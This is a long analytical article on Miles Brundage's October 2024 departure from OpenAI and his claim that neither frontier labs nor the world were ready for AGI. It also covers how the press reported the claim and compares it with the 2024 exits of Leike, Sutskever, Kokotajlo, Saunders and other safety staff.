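# Reactions to Miles Brundage's statement that no one is ready for AGI, and the 2024 departures from OpenAI

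## What Brundage said, and what he meant by "ready"

OpenAI is the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

On Wednesday 23 October 2024, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, announced that he was leaving the company and that Friday would be his last day. He posted his message to colleagues on X and published a longer question-and-answer account, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, on his Substack newsletter. In it he looked back on more than six years at the company. He had come from academic work on technology policy in 2018 to be a research scientist on the policy team, and later ran policy research. His teams started OpenAI's external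 red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and led the work on its first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and the tests the company ran.

Brundage's last team at OpenAI was AGI Readiness, which Fortune (2024) described as thinking about policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI. Brundage, whose job title included the word "readiness", advised OpenAI's executives and board. Several of the company's best-known safety researchers had left earlier that year.

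### Three claims in one sentence

Early in the post, after explaining why he is leaving, Brundage asks how OpenAI and the world are doing on AGI readiness. He answers that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that "the world is also not ready". A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. Brundage had rather different grounds for his judgments of OpenAI, its rivals and everybody else.

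Brundage wrote that he had already told OpenAI's executives and board a fair amount about what the company needed to do and where the gaps were. He didn't publish that advice, and the post identifies no missing safeguard or failed test, so readers lacked the material they would need to check his judgement of the company.

He presumably knew less about the other labs, since he had spent those six years at OpenAI. He didn't name any rivals or rank the labs. Including them mainly rules out reading his resignation as a sign that OpenAI had fallen behind more careful competitors.

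The world's readiness, as Brundage meant it, was its ability to manage powerful AI, including by regulating OpenAI and similar companies. His post goes into the most detail on this subject. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within a few years at most, which left little time to set up new institutions. He considered the part of the US government that oversees exports of advanced chips badly short of staff and money. He also thought that many of the policy ideas in circulation were bad, or too vague to judge. Outsiders can use public information to dispute these claims, but not to dispute his assessment of OpenAI.

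### The qualifications

Brundage hedged in the next sentence, writing that he didn't think the statement was controversial among OpenAI's leadership. This is only his account of what others believe, but the end of the post slightly supports it. There he thanks 29 people for input on earlier versions, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Commenting on a draft doesn't imply agreement, and Brundage says that the views are his own. Still, it's hard to see the statement as something he disclosed without OpenAI's knowledge.

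He then distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready "at the relevant time", and did not say whether OpenAI or the world was on track. He said the remaining gaps were substantial enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

That last remark shows how much work Brundage saw ahead, but I think it leaves open whether the most important parts would be finished in time. Two months later, in *Time's Up for AI Policy*, he called it "almost certain" that companies would build and deploy AI better than humans in nearly every cognitive domain within a few years. Work that takes a whole career would not all be done by then, but a field can need lifelong attention without being in a state of failure. Aviation safety, for example, employs people for whole careers, and passengers fly in the meantime.

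His last qualification was that the term AGI is "overloaded". It suggests a threshold crossed on a particular day, but he thought of capability as a matter of degree. His team had been fleshing out a "levels of AI" framework, and he hoped to publish a paper on it with OpenAI. The company's five-step scale had become public that summer, and Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out in her headline that AGI was missing from it. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI’s AGI Czar Quits*, described the top step as AI that can do the work of an organisation, and wrote that OpenAI placed itself on the verge of the second, human-level reasoning.

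Later disputes support his point about the terminology. After Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5, the policy writer Dean Ball said it basically met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed and called for clearer milestones. Because informed people disagree about whether AGI already exists, "ready for AGI" needs a definition that doesn't depend on whether it does.

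Brundage defined "ready" roughly as being able to develop, deploy and govern "increasingly capable AI systems" in a way that is safe, secure and beneficial.

A company could build a model that behaves well and still fail to meet this definition because thieves could copy the model, or because the gains went to a small group of people. Companies mostly control development and deployment, but governance also requires governments, so no lab could make the world ready by itself. The definition also sets no fixed threshold, since "increasingly capable" means that the requirement grows as the systems improve. Brundage didn't say which level of capability he had in mind when he wrote that nobody had met the requirement, so two people could accept his wording and still disagree about whether a given lab was ready for next year's model.

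### Ready and on track

Suppose a town needs a 1,000-metre flood barrier before the flood season starts in 25 weeks. The builders have finished 500 metres and add 25 metres a week. The town isn't ready, because if the river rose tonight, water would pour through the gap. But it is on track, because the remaining 500 metres will take 20 weeks.

The two statements require different evidence. An inspector can find out whether the town is ready by measuring the gap and testing the finished part. To find out whether it's on track, she needs to know how fast the crew works, whether the council has paid for the rest of the concrete, whether the ground is softer under the second half, and when the rain will come. If forecasters now expect the rain ten weeks sooner, the crew will have built 875 metres when the water arrives. The town is then no longer on track, even though the barrier is as long as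 it was the day before.

For AI, evidence about present readiness would include whether a lab could stop a capable attacker from stealing its best model today, or whether any regulator has the staff and legal power to inspect that model. Whether the lab is on track depends on how quickly such safeguards are improving compared with the models. Brundage said being on track was "a complex function" of how safety and security culture develops, how regulation changes organisations' incentives, how capable AI turns out to be, how hard safety turns out to be, and "various other factors". He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board steps in the right direction on culture.

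The barrier is an easier case than AI in at least two respects. The town knows when it needs the barrier, but nobody knows the equivalent date for AI. The town's builders also have no influence over the river, whereas AI companies work on safety while developing the systems that create the risk. A lab that has fallen behind could therefore catch up by working faster on safety or by releasing powerful systems later.

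The farewell post leaves the question of the trend open, but Brundage had tried to answer it before. In *Scoring Humanity's Progress on AI Governance*, Brundage (2023) graded progress on the rough assumption that AGI or superintelligence would arrive within the decade. The grades took current trends into account and measured whether humanity was on track, so he explained that even an A- wouldn't mean "that we're ready today". Shared understanding of the stakes got a B-, regulatory infrastructure a C+, and technical tools for safety and policy a C-. Public influence over private decisions about AI got a D+, as did steering the technology towards beneficial and defensive uses. Society's resilience to things like deepfakes and job losses got an F.

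According to the dates in Buteau's *Lessons from Miles Brundage*, Brundage reposted these grades on Substack the day he announced his resignation. They were probably the closest he had to a public answer at the time, though an imperfect one. They were 17 months old, they graded humanity rather than OpenAI, and he noted that his gut feeling was closer to the B- than to the other grades because he expected shared understanding to lead to progress in the other areas.

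He has since become more pessimistic about the trend, at least for government. Late in 2024 he wrote that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. In February 2026 he wrote in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that "we are running well behind on that goal".

### Why he left, and what he told his colleagues

In the post, Brundage gave three reasons for leaving OpenAI and said it was hard to tell which mattered most. He did not write there that he was leaving because the company wasn't ready.

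One reason Brundage left was opportunity cost. He had no time for research he thought important, and OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed what it put out, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He thought it was reasonable for a company to set some limits on publication, and had helped write OpenAI's own, but for him "the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, since it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working in it every day, and he accepted that people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Lastly, he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. Its leaders had heard his advice on the company's readiness, and he thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside.

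His advice to anyone considering a job at OpenAI was nonetheless "in many/most cases, yes". This is consistent with the readiness passage. Brundage argued that regulation determines few of the decisions at a frontier lab, so much depends on the people who work there and the culture they create. If the company still has gaps to close, it needs staff who want to close them. He especially encouraged work on safety, security and spreading the benefits widely, but he also saw value in people who build products or more capable models and use their influence to make them safer.

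The message to staff is more urgent. Obsolete's *End of an Era* printed the full text, transcribed by the AI model Claude from Brundage's screenshots. He told his colleagues that "we only have so much time to uplevel our culture and processes" before the very powerful systems he expected arrived. He wanted rigorous decisions about deployment, including internal deployment (a company's own use of its models), which he thought would matter more and more.

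Some colleagues had told him they were sad to lose someone willing to raise concerns. He thought this assumed that speaking up is harmful to the person who does it and that only certain people can do it, and he replied that people almost always overestimate the harm. OpenAI "won't make the right decisions if we succumb to groupthink", he wrote, so his colleagues had an obligation to speak up, kindly, even when it was hard.

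OpenAI broke up Brundage's team when he left. The economic research group, which had recently been part of the team, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and the company spread the other members across other teams. Brundage was working with Josh Achiam to hand over some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Altman had announced a month earlier. OpenAI later broke up that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

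Brundage appears from his post to have left OpenAI on good terms. He planned to start or join a nonprofit for AI policy research and advocacy, and the company offered it funding, free model credits and early access to new models. OpenAI also assured him that it wouldn't review the work before publication. He said he appreciated the offer but hadn't decided whether to accept it, because doing so might compromise his independence or other people's belief in it. He later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on independent checks of AI companies' safety and security claims.

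The phrase "no one is ready for AGI" is other people's paraphrase and appears in neither the post nor the staff message. Al-Sibai, for instance, wrote that Brundage was warning "that nobody is ready for what's coming next". This is a fair enough summary of his sentence, which said that neither the frontier labs nor the world was ready. But readers who know only the paraphrase will probably picture AGI as a single event, and mistake a statement about how far preparations had got by October 2024 for a prediction that those preparations will fail.

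## How the press, OpenAI, colleagues and critics received it

Brundage's post runs to thousands of words, so most people who heard about his statement probably learned of it from a news story. Their understanding depended on which of his four qualifications the reporter kept: his remarks about OpenAI's leaders, being on track, the remaining gaps and the term AGI.

### What the first reports kept

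CNBC's story, which also ran on NBC DFW as *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*, quoted Brundage's sentence about frontier labs and the world but none of his accompanying remarks, then moved on to his plans for a nonprofit. At Fortune, Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, included the remark about OpenAI's leaders but not the one about being on track. The Verge's *Departing OpenAI leader says no company is ready for AGI* (2024) includes both remarks but ends the quotation just before the bracket about the remaining gaps. Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, left out both the trend and the gaps but reported his point that AGI isn't a yes-or-no matter. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* has only the original sentence. The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely gave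 the fullest account in his newsletter, Obsolete, reproducing the sentence and the whole of the next one. He also included Brundage's definition of readiness, but not his complaint about the term AGI.

| Report | Not controversial among OpenAI's leaders | On track is a separate question | Gaps enough for the rest of his career | AGI is not a single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, via NBC DFW | No | No | No | No |
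| Meyer, Fortune | Yes | No | No | No |
| The Verge | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Al-Sibai, Futurism | Changed | No | No | Yes |
| The Decoder | No | No | No | No |
| Lovely, Obsolete | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but gives his definition |

Leaving out the on-track remark makes the statement sound more like a forecast of failure than it was. The Verge's version, which left out the bracket, sounds more hopeful because readers learned that OpenAI might be on track but not that Brundage saw a career's worth of work ahead. Lovely, who quoted both halves in Obsolete, called the clarification "less than reassuring".

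Brundage's remark that he believed OpenAI's leaders would accept his statement probably does most to change how a reader sees him, because without it he looks like a whistleblower contradicting his bosses. Al-Sibai made this less clear by writing that he had "shared his outlook with OpenAI's leadership". Brundage had told executives about the gaps, but that doesn't mean they agreed with him.

Some reporters also added to what Brundage wrote. The Decoder said he had "serious concerns about this development", meaning the closure of his team, and cited the readiness sentence as evidence. But Brundage wrote that sentence in answer to a question about how OpenAI and the world were doing. He mentioned the closure two questions later, in a short paragraph about who was moving where, and gave no opinion of it. The Decoder also reported him as saying that tech companies have strong financial motives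 to resist effective regulation, which he didn't write. That claim closely resembles a line from a June 2024 open letter by current and former OpenAI employees, which CNBC had quoted in its story about Brundage, so the writer may have mixed up the two.

Brundage made a different argument about incentives. He said that private and public interests diverge, and that companies struggle to verify one another's safety, so each expects the others to cut corners. Meyer quoted much of this and introduced it as a complaint about AI companies in general. Brundage was writing about "companies and governments", and he added that he wasn't commenting specifically on OpenAI.

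The Verge wrote that commercialisation had "long concerned" Brundage, who had expressed reservations when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019. His own words from that year, which Lovely printed in Obsolete, are more favourable to the company. Brundage said he had been worried at first but had "since come around", because OpenAI had taken steps to protect its mission and so many colleagues shared the worry. He may have changed his mind again by 2024, when OpenAI was reportedly under pressure from its latest funding round to restructure as a for-profit, but he didn't mention the restructuring when he explained why he was leaving.

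Most of the coverage presented the resignation as one more in a series. CNBC, Fortune, The Decoder and Business Insider all used the word "another" in their headlines. In Business Insider's *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI*, Rafieyan led with Brundage's wish for independence and freedom to publish. The blogger Zvi filed the news under "Another One Bites the Dust" in *AI #87*.

Brundage did leave amid a series of departures. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Lovely later gave the figure as "more than half". But most reports also quoted Jan Leike, who had quit in May and accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, so a reader could easily assume that Brundage was making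 the same accusation.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI didn't dispute Brundage's statement. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a story carried by NBC DFW, that the company fully supported his decision to pursue policy research outside industry and was "deeply grateful" for his contributions. The spokesperson added that independent research would let him have an impact on a wider scale, which is close to what Brundage had written.

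The spokesperson addressed only the resignation, and didn't say whether OpenAI was ready for AGI, what gaps Brundage had pointed out to the board, or whether the company was on track to close them. The spokesperson also didn't say whether OpenAI's leaders agreed with Brundage. That should have been the easiest question to answer, since he had made a claim about their beliefs and they only had to confirm or deny it.

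OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that Brundage was right. Altman had given input on an earlier version of the post, so the company had time to prepare an objection to its most quotable line, but companies rarely argue publicly with a well-liked employee who is leaving.

### What his colleagues said

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk and a longtime collaborator of Brundage's, tweeted "Miles is leaving OpenAI = end of an era". Belfield had commented on a draft of Brundage's post. His tweet is a tribute to Brundage and doesn't address whether anyone is ready for AGI.

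Lovely took his headline in Obsolete from the tweet and went further, calling the departure a sign that "OpenAI, as we knew it, is dead". As evidence, he looked up four papers Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020 and found that, of the 29 authors who were at OpenAI when the papers came out, five still worked there. Lovely conceded that five years is a very long time at a startup, and he gave no comparable figure for OpenAI's other early employees. His count also doesn't establish whether the people who replaced the departed authors were less careful.

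One reader, who had co-written an account of the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, compared OpenAI to BP, which the reader said had made itself efficient by removing redundancy until no one was left who could say no. OpenAI, however, kept the members of Brundage's team and reassigned them, so the comparison depends on whether they could continue the same work.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage on policy and AGI readiness, left OpenAI in late 2024. In a farewell message, she told colleagues that after his departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team, she could pursue OpenAI's mission better elsewhere. She urged them to take seriously that the company's current approach to safety "might not be sufficient" for the far more powerful systems it expected within the decade. Like Brundage, she warned about a shortfall without predicting a disaster.

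In May 2026, Elon Musk's lawyers called Campbell to testify in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which he claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that the readiness team had worried particularly about a few companies controlling a disproportionate share of AI capability. OpenAI gave the team's members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none in which she could focus on the work she wanted to do. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work.

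She also gave an example of a failed safeguard, which Brundage's post lacks. Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that she didn't consider that model a huge risk but worried about the precedent, because she wanted people to follow good safety processes reliably by the time the models became more powerful.

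Under cross-examination, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the AI company Musk founded. This doesn't conflict with Brundage's statement, because OpenAI could be safer than xAI and still not be ready for AGI. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, and Musk said he would appeal. The jurors ruled only on Musk's claims, none of which was about whether OpenAI had been ready for AGI.

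Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who reported to Brundage, resigned three weeks after him. In a message quoted in Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, Ngo wrote that the events of the past year had made it "harder for me to trust" that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term. Data Center Dynamics printed a passage in which he wrote that the "making AGI" part of the mission of making AGI go well seemed "well on track", but that he and others had gradually realised how much harder it was to contribute to the "go well" part, especially to preventing existential risks.

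Of these colleagues, Ngo came closest to addressing the question Brundage had left open. He was writing about how hard it is for someone like him to help, and he gave no single main reason for leaving. He didn't quite say that readiness is falling behind, but it probably is if the systems are arriving on schedule and making them go well is proving harder than people expected.

Steven Adler, who had also commented on Brundage's draft, had led safety work on product launches and speculative long-term systems. He left OpenAI late in 2024 and announced it the following January. "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today", he wrote in a post that Fortune reported (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Alignment means keeping AI working toward human goals. Adler thought that the faster the labs raced, the less likely anyone was to find a solution in time, because even a lab that wanted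 to be responsible had to keep up with rivals who might cut corners.

Adler reasons about rivals much as Brundage does, but in more frightened language. His claim is narrower, since alignment is only one part of readiness as Brundage defined it. It is also easier for outsiders to assess, because a lab that had solved alignment would have strong reason to announce it, while nobody outside OpenAI could see the gaps Brundage had described to the board.

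Campbell, Ngo and Adler shared some of Brundage's concerns, so he wasn't alone. But all three had chosen to leave, and satisfied employees don't write farewell messages, so we can't infer from theirs what most of OpenAI's staff thought.

### Explaining the mild tone

Brundage wrote that OpenAI wasn't ready for AGI, which it was trying to build. In the same post, he called his position there "essentially my dream job" and encouraged other people to apply. Several writers tried to explain how these statements fit together.

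Brundage may have meant what he wrote. Meyer found no "overt swipes" at OpenAI in the post, and Lovely accepted that Brundage might have few complaints. His later career fits this reading. He had written that he wanted to study how companies could credibly demonstrate safety while protecting their intellectual property, and Lawfare's *Miles Brundage* lists him as founding executive director of AVERI, which works on much the same problem. He could have founded AVERI and still had hidden grievances, but his stated reasons were real, so other explanations can only add to them.

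An X user called @renormalized argued that OpenAI's executives hadn't been listening. Brundage would surely have more to say in future, so if he had finished advising them, "the natural conclusion is that he saw they weren't listening". Lovely quoted this approvingly in Obsolete. But Brundage hadn't written that he was finished, only that he had told the executives and the board "a fair amount" about what OpenAI needed to do, and had done "much" of what he set out to do. The tweet was also about a different kind of advice, on AI policy and especially the need for regulation. And Brundage was excited to see the company "continue to ramp up" its investment in safety culture, which suggests he thought some of this was already happening. Still, he never said that the executives had acted on his advice, and he might have if he had been pleased with their response. @renormalized could be right,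 but the argument depends on inferring Brundage's view from what he didn't say.

Meyer suggested that Brundage's job had shrunk from safety testing and the governance of current AI to, by 2024, only a possible superhuman AGI. OpenAI had also hired senior people with political experience, including Anna Makanju, Chris Lehane and Ronnie Chatterji, who took over parts of his work. People in Silicon Valley call this "getting layered". Meyer wrote that losing the economists to Chatterji "may be" what finally pushed Brundage out, and noted that Brundage had not immediately responded to a request for comment.

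Brundage's post gives some support to Meyer's suggestion. He wrote that the economists had been part of his team "until recently", so they had apparently left it before he left OpenAI. Yet he also thanked his managers for trusting him with "increasing responsibilities", and his last job gave him access to the board. Meyer's suggestion also explains his departure better than his politeness about it, since people whose roles shrink are often bitter.

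Lovely hypothesized that when a safety researcher quits because OpenAI won't give the work enough resources, saying so publicly puts pressure on the company and may make regulation more likely, but also discourages other safety-minded people from applying. Losing these applicants does no harm if the company's leaders will never change, because the new hires wouldn't have made a difference. But if the leaders might change, the criticism could leave the first company to build AGI without the employees most likely to make it careful.

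Brundage clearly held some of the beliefs that this hypothesis needs. He stressed how much depends on a lab's culture and told his colleagues that OpenAI needed employees who cared deeply about the mission. Lovely fairly called this evidence "indirect". There is no sign that Brundage thought worse of OpenAI than he let on. He also published the sentence most likely to put off a careful applicant, in answer to a question he had chosen to pose himself. It seems more likely that he believed what he wrote and chose his emphasis with future recruits in mind.

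Brundage's post supports OpenAI's critics most on the subject of publishing. Lovely summarised the relevant passage as OpenAI "policing his publications too harshly", and Meyer wrote that the company had placed increasingly restrictive limits on him. Both recalled that Altman had turned on Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, over a paper she had co-written that implicitly criticised the company. Brundage did say that he hadn't always agreed with OpenAI on reviewing publications, but he also accepted the need for some limits. He was therefore describing a bad fit more than an abuse, although the effect on what the public could read was much the same.

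Tact may also have influenced Brundage's post. OpenAI had offered to support his next project, he was still handing over work to people there, and he had spent six years with colleagues he admired. He worried that the offer might compromise his independence, and a reader can reasonably have the same worry about the post.

### Doubts about the statement

According to The Decoder, some critics of Altman argued that the team closures meant either that OpenAI no longer saw advanced AI as an immediate possibility or that it was being irresponsible about safety. The article didn't name these critics. It also noted that Altman was still arguing that AGI was feasible and imminent, which counts against the first explanation. He might have been saying this for investors' benefit, but then the critics would need evidence of what he really believed.

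The closure of Brundage's team doesn't by itself show that OpenAI was irresponsible. The team mostly gave advice and did research, and a company can move such people to other teams without losing their work. This defence of OpenAI was reasonable in October 2024 but has weakened since. Campbell found no place to continue her work, and OpenAI later broke up the Mission Alignment team, which had been due to take over some of Brundage's projects. Neither fact proves that OpenAI was careless, but together they make it less likely that the company had only rearranged the same work.

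Mind Matters' *OpenAI disbands team that was preparing for human-level AI* doubted that human-level AI was much of a threat. It cited a test in which the writer William Dembski asked ChatGPT to rewrite James Joyce in Joyce's own style and got poor results. The article also questioned why OpenAI would disband the team if the threat was as serious as Brundage seemed to think, and suggested that many industry leaders might privately sense that chatbots have fundamental limits.

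It is fair to ask about the closure, but Brundage's own argument can explain it. He expected companies to underinvest in safety by default, because they don't bear the full consequences of the risks they create. If he was right, a company might well close such a team while the danger was real, so the closure is weak evidence of how large the danger is. A bad pastiche of Joyce from a 2024 chatbot is some evidence about the chatbot's literary ability, but hardly any about security or the concentration of power, and readiness as Brundage defined it doesn't depend on a machine matching humans at everything.

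People who doubt that AGI is near can still take Brundage seriously, because they can think the labs are both overselling their technology and handling it badly. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about AGI, republished the Obsolete article in his newsletter.

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, some commenters doubted Brundage's standing or motives. His doctorate is in the human and social dimensions of science and technology, so an engineer might reasonably ask how he would know whether a lab can control an advanced model. But much of what he meant by readiness isn't engineering, and someone without a computer science degree can see that an export office is short of staff or that a company has skipped its own safety review.

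Doubts about his motives are harder to dismiss. He was about to seek cofounders and fundraising advice for an AI policy nonprofit, and such organisations do better when people are alarmed. This matters more for his verdict on OpenAI, which readers can't check, than for the claims they can. Campbell's farewell message supports that verdict a little, since she warned her colleagues of much the same thing and left with no new job to promote.

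## How his statement compares with those of Leike, Sutskever, Kokotajlo and Saunders

Brundage's statement differs from Jan Leike's, though readers could easily take them for the same complaint. Leike was one of four well-known people who left OpenAI between February and May 2024, and the four didn't agree with one another. Three of them, Leike, Ilya Sutskever and William Saunders, worked on Superalignment, a team OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. The fourth, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance.

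### William Saunders

Saunders resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024 after three years as a member of technical staff. He mentioned this on the forum LessWrong without giving a reason. When someone asked for one, he replied "no comment", according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a roundup that Zvi published in May.

Futurism's *Safety Theater* reported that Saunders later compared OpenAI to the company that built the Titanic, a ship called unsinkable that carried too few lifeboats. On 17 September, five weeks before Brundage's post, Saunders testified to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) said he resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would "by themselves" make responsible decisions about AGI.

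Saunders told the senators that he expected OpenAI to say it was improving, but that he and others who had resigned "doubt they will be ready in time". He extended this doubt to the whole industry because every company has an incentive to put speed first. Brundage later addressed the same question in almost the same words, but left open whether anyone would be ready in time.

Saunders also gave specific details, which Brundage's post lacks. He testified that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous capabilities, but said it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigor. His testimony deserves more weight than a post on X because lying to Congress is a crime. But it describes OpenAI as he knew it up to February 2024,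 and the company may have fixed the access controls by the time Brundage called it unready.

### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. *OpenAI Exodus* quotes his explanation that he was "losing confidence" that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth.

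In June Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first, a remark that Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reprinted. In August he told Goldman that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails". Brundage wrote something similar about OpenAI two months later, so he wasn't the first former employee to call the company unready.

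Like Brundage, Kokotajlo complained about limits on publishing. He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. Both men warned colleagues who stayed at OpenAI against groupthink.

They differed most over OpenAI's leaders. The board fired Altman in November 2023 and soon reinstated him, and three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo said this "sealed the deal", and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had since seemed to be consolidating power, though he admitted he could not see what went on behind the scenes. Obsolete pointed out that Brundage was among the first to sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return. But more than 700 of the 770 employees signed it, and at least one later had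 second thoughts, so Brundage's signature is weak evidence of what he thought of Altman a year later.

### Ilya Sutskever

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, announced his departure on 14 May 2024. In his post, he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous", praised Altman, Brockman and two other leaders, and said he was "confident" that under them the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial". The post contained no protest, though many people had expected one because he had voted to fire Altman and then changed his mind.

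Taken literally, this is a yes to the question Brundage wouldn't answer. Readers of the forum thread *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI* disagreed about whether to take it literally. One thought that little can be learned from farewell messages because people have reasons to be nice. Another replied that Sutskever could have been nice without mentioning safety. A third suggested that "confident" might mean a 95% chance of a good outcome and a 5% chance that everyone dies.

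I think the second reader has the stronger argument. Politeness explains why Sutskever said something kind, but not why he volunteered a forecast about the exact thing people were worried about. He later founded a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence, which is some evidence against this, but someone who thinks OpenAI will succeed might still want to try a different approach or have a lab of his own. In the thread *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc*, one commenter worried about a pattern in which an unhappy engineer leaves to start a more careful lab and the race gains another competitor.

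### Jan Leike and the end of the Superalignment team

Leike, who had been OpenAI's head of alignment and had led Superalignment with Sutskever, left on 16 May and explained why in a thread on X the next day. He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for alignment research, but he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". He wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to ...".

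Leike wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into "getting ready for the next generations of models", including work on security, monitoring and societal impact. He said he was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there."

Leike's statement contrasts most sharply with Brundage's. Both thought OpenAI had a lot left to do, but Leike said he was worried about where it was heading, while Brundage raised that question without answering it. Leike's disagreement with Sutskever may be more surprising, because the two had run the same team. Within three days of each other, Sutskever expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AGI safely and Leike expressed fear that it was off course.

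Timing may explain some of the difference between Leike's and Brundage's statements. OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May and made it an independent committee of the board in September. In August it gave a board seat to Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security. Brundage counted recent additions to the board as steps in the right direction, and Leike couldn't have known about them when he made his statement. But in July OpenAI had moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness for catastrophic risks, to a job focused on AI reasoning. The company told CNBC, in a story carried by NBC DFW, that he would still work on safety. In October, an observer could reasonably have seen these changes as either progress or a setback on safety.

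*Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team as the team's leaders left and folded its work into the company's wider research. When OpenAI announced the team less than a year earlier, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to use over four years. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A member of the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often turned down requests for a fraction of the promised amount, and Fortune reported that the team never got its 20%.

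The promise was smaller than it sounds, as the AI policy researcher Zack Stein-Perlman noticed at the time. It was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not 20% of whatever it would have later. If the company's computing power doubled every year, it would have 16 times as much after four years, and the promised amount would equal 1.25% of that. If OpenAI found even this too much to hand over, Leike's complaint about priorities looks stronger.

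Altman replied that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". He and Brockman followed with a longer statement, which mostly listed things OpenAI had already done. Zvi couldn't find any new information in it. But they also wrote that they weren't sure when they would reach their safety bar for releasing future systems, and that "there's no proven playbook" for getting to AGI. Brundage's remark that his statement wouldn't be controversial among OpenAI's leaders is easier to believe because two of them had publicly conceded something similar five months earlier.

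### Thirty staff, then sixteen

Kokotajlo told Goldman in August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI and about 16 remained, which was the basis for his estimate that nearly half had left. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up", he said.

Kokotajlo had left in April, so he presumably relied in part on friends still at OpenAI, and the total depends on whom one counts as working on AGI safety. But his estimate can be roughly checked. *OpenAI Exodus* lists seven safety researchers who left in the six months to May, and Goldman names eight others who left later or whom the earlier list missed. That makes 15, and Kokotajlo's figures imply 14. The lists cover a slightly longer period than his estimate and leave out any new hires, but he was clearly close.

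His account of why they left is less certain, because he said he couldn't speak for everyone and only suspected that they shared his view of the company. He also acknowledged that some of the Superalignment staff who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

OpenAI didn't offer a different number. In a reply that Fortune added to the story the next day, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. Some prominent researchers wouldn't have minded the losses much, because they thought people exaggerated AI's threat to humanity. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun all held this view.

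### The non-disparagement agreements

The tone of each statement is hard to interpret, because OpenAI had been making departing staff choose between money and the freedom to criticise the company. Kokotajlo shared the details with Kelsey Piper of Vox, who published them on 17 May, the day of Leike's thread.

New employees signed paperwork that required them to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving or lose equity they had already earned. Such a release normally only waives legal claims against the company. OpenAI's release also contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even on the basis of public information, and a promise not to reveal that the agreement existed. For many staff, the equity was worth more than their salary. Even those who signed could sell it only at events that OpenAI ran, and the company could exclude them.

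Piper found that the other leading AI labs had no such policy. Altman acknowledged the clause about cancelling equity, said OpenAI had never used it, and promised to fix the paperwork. Zvi complained that the fix was at first only an invitation to contact Altman privately. OpenAI later emailed former employees to release them from their non-disparagement agreements.

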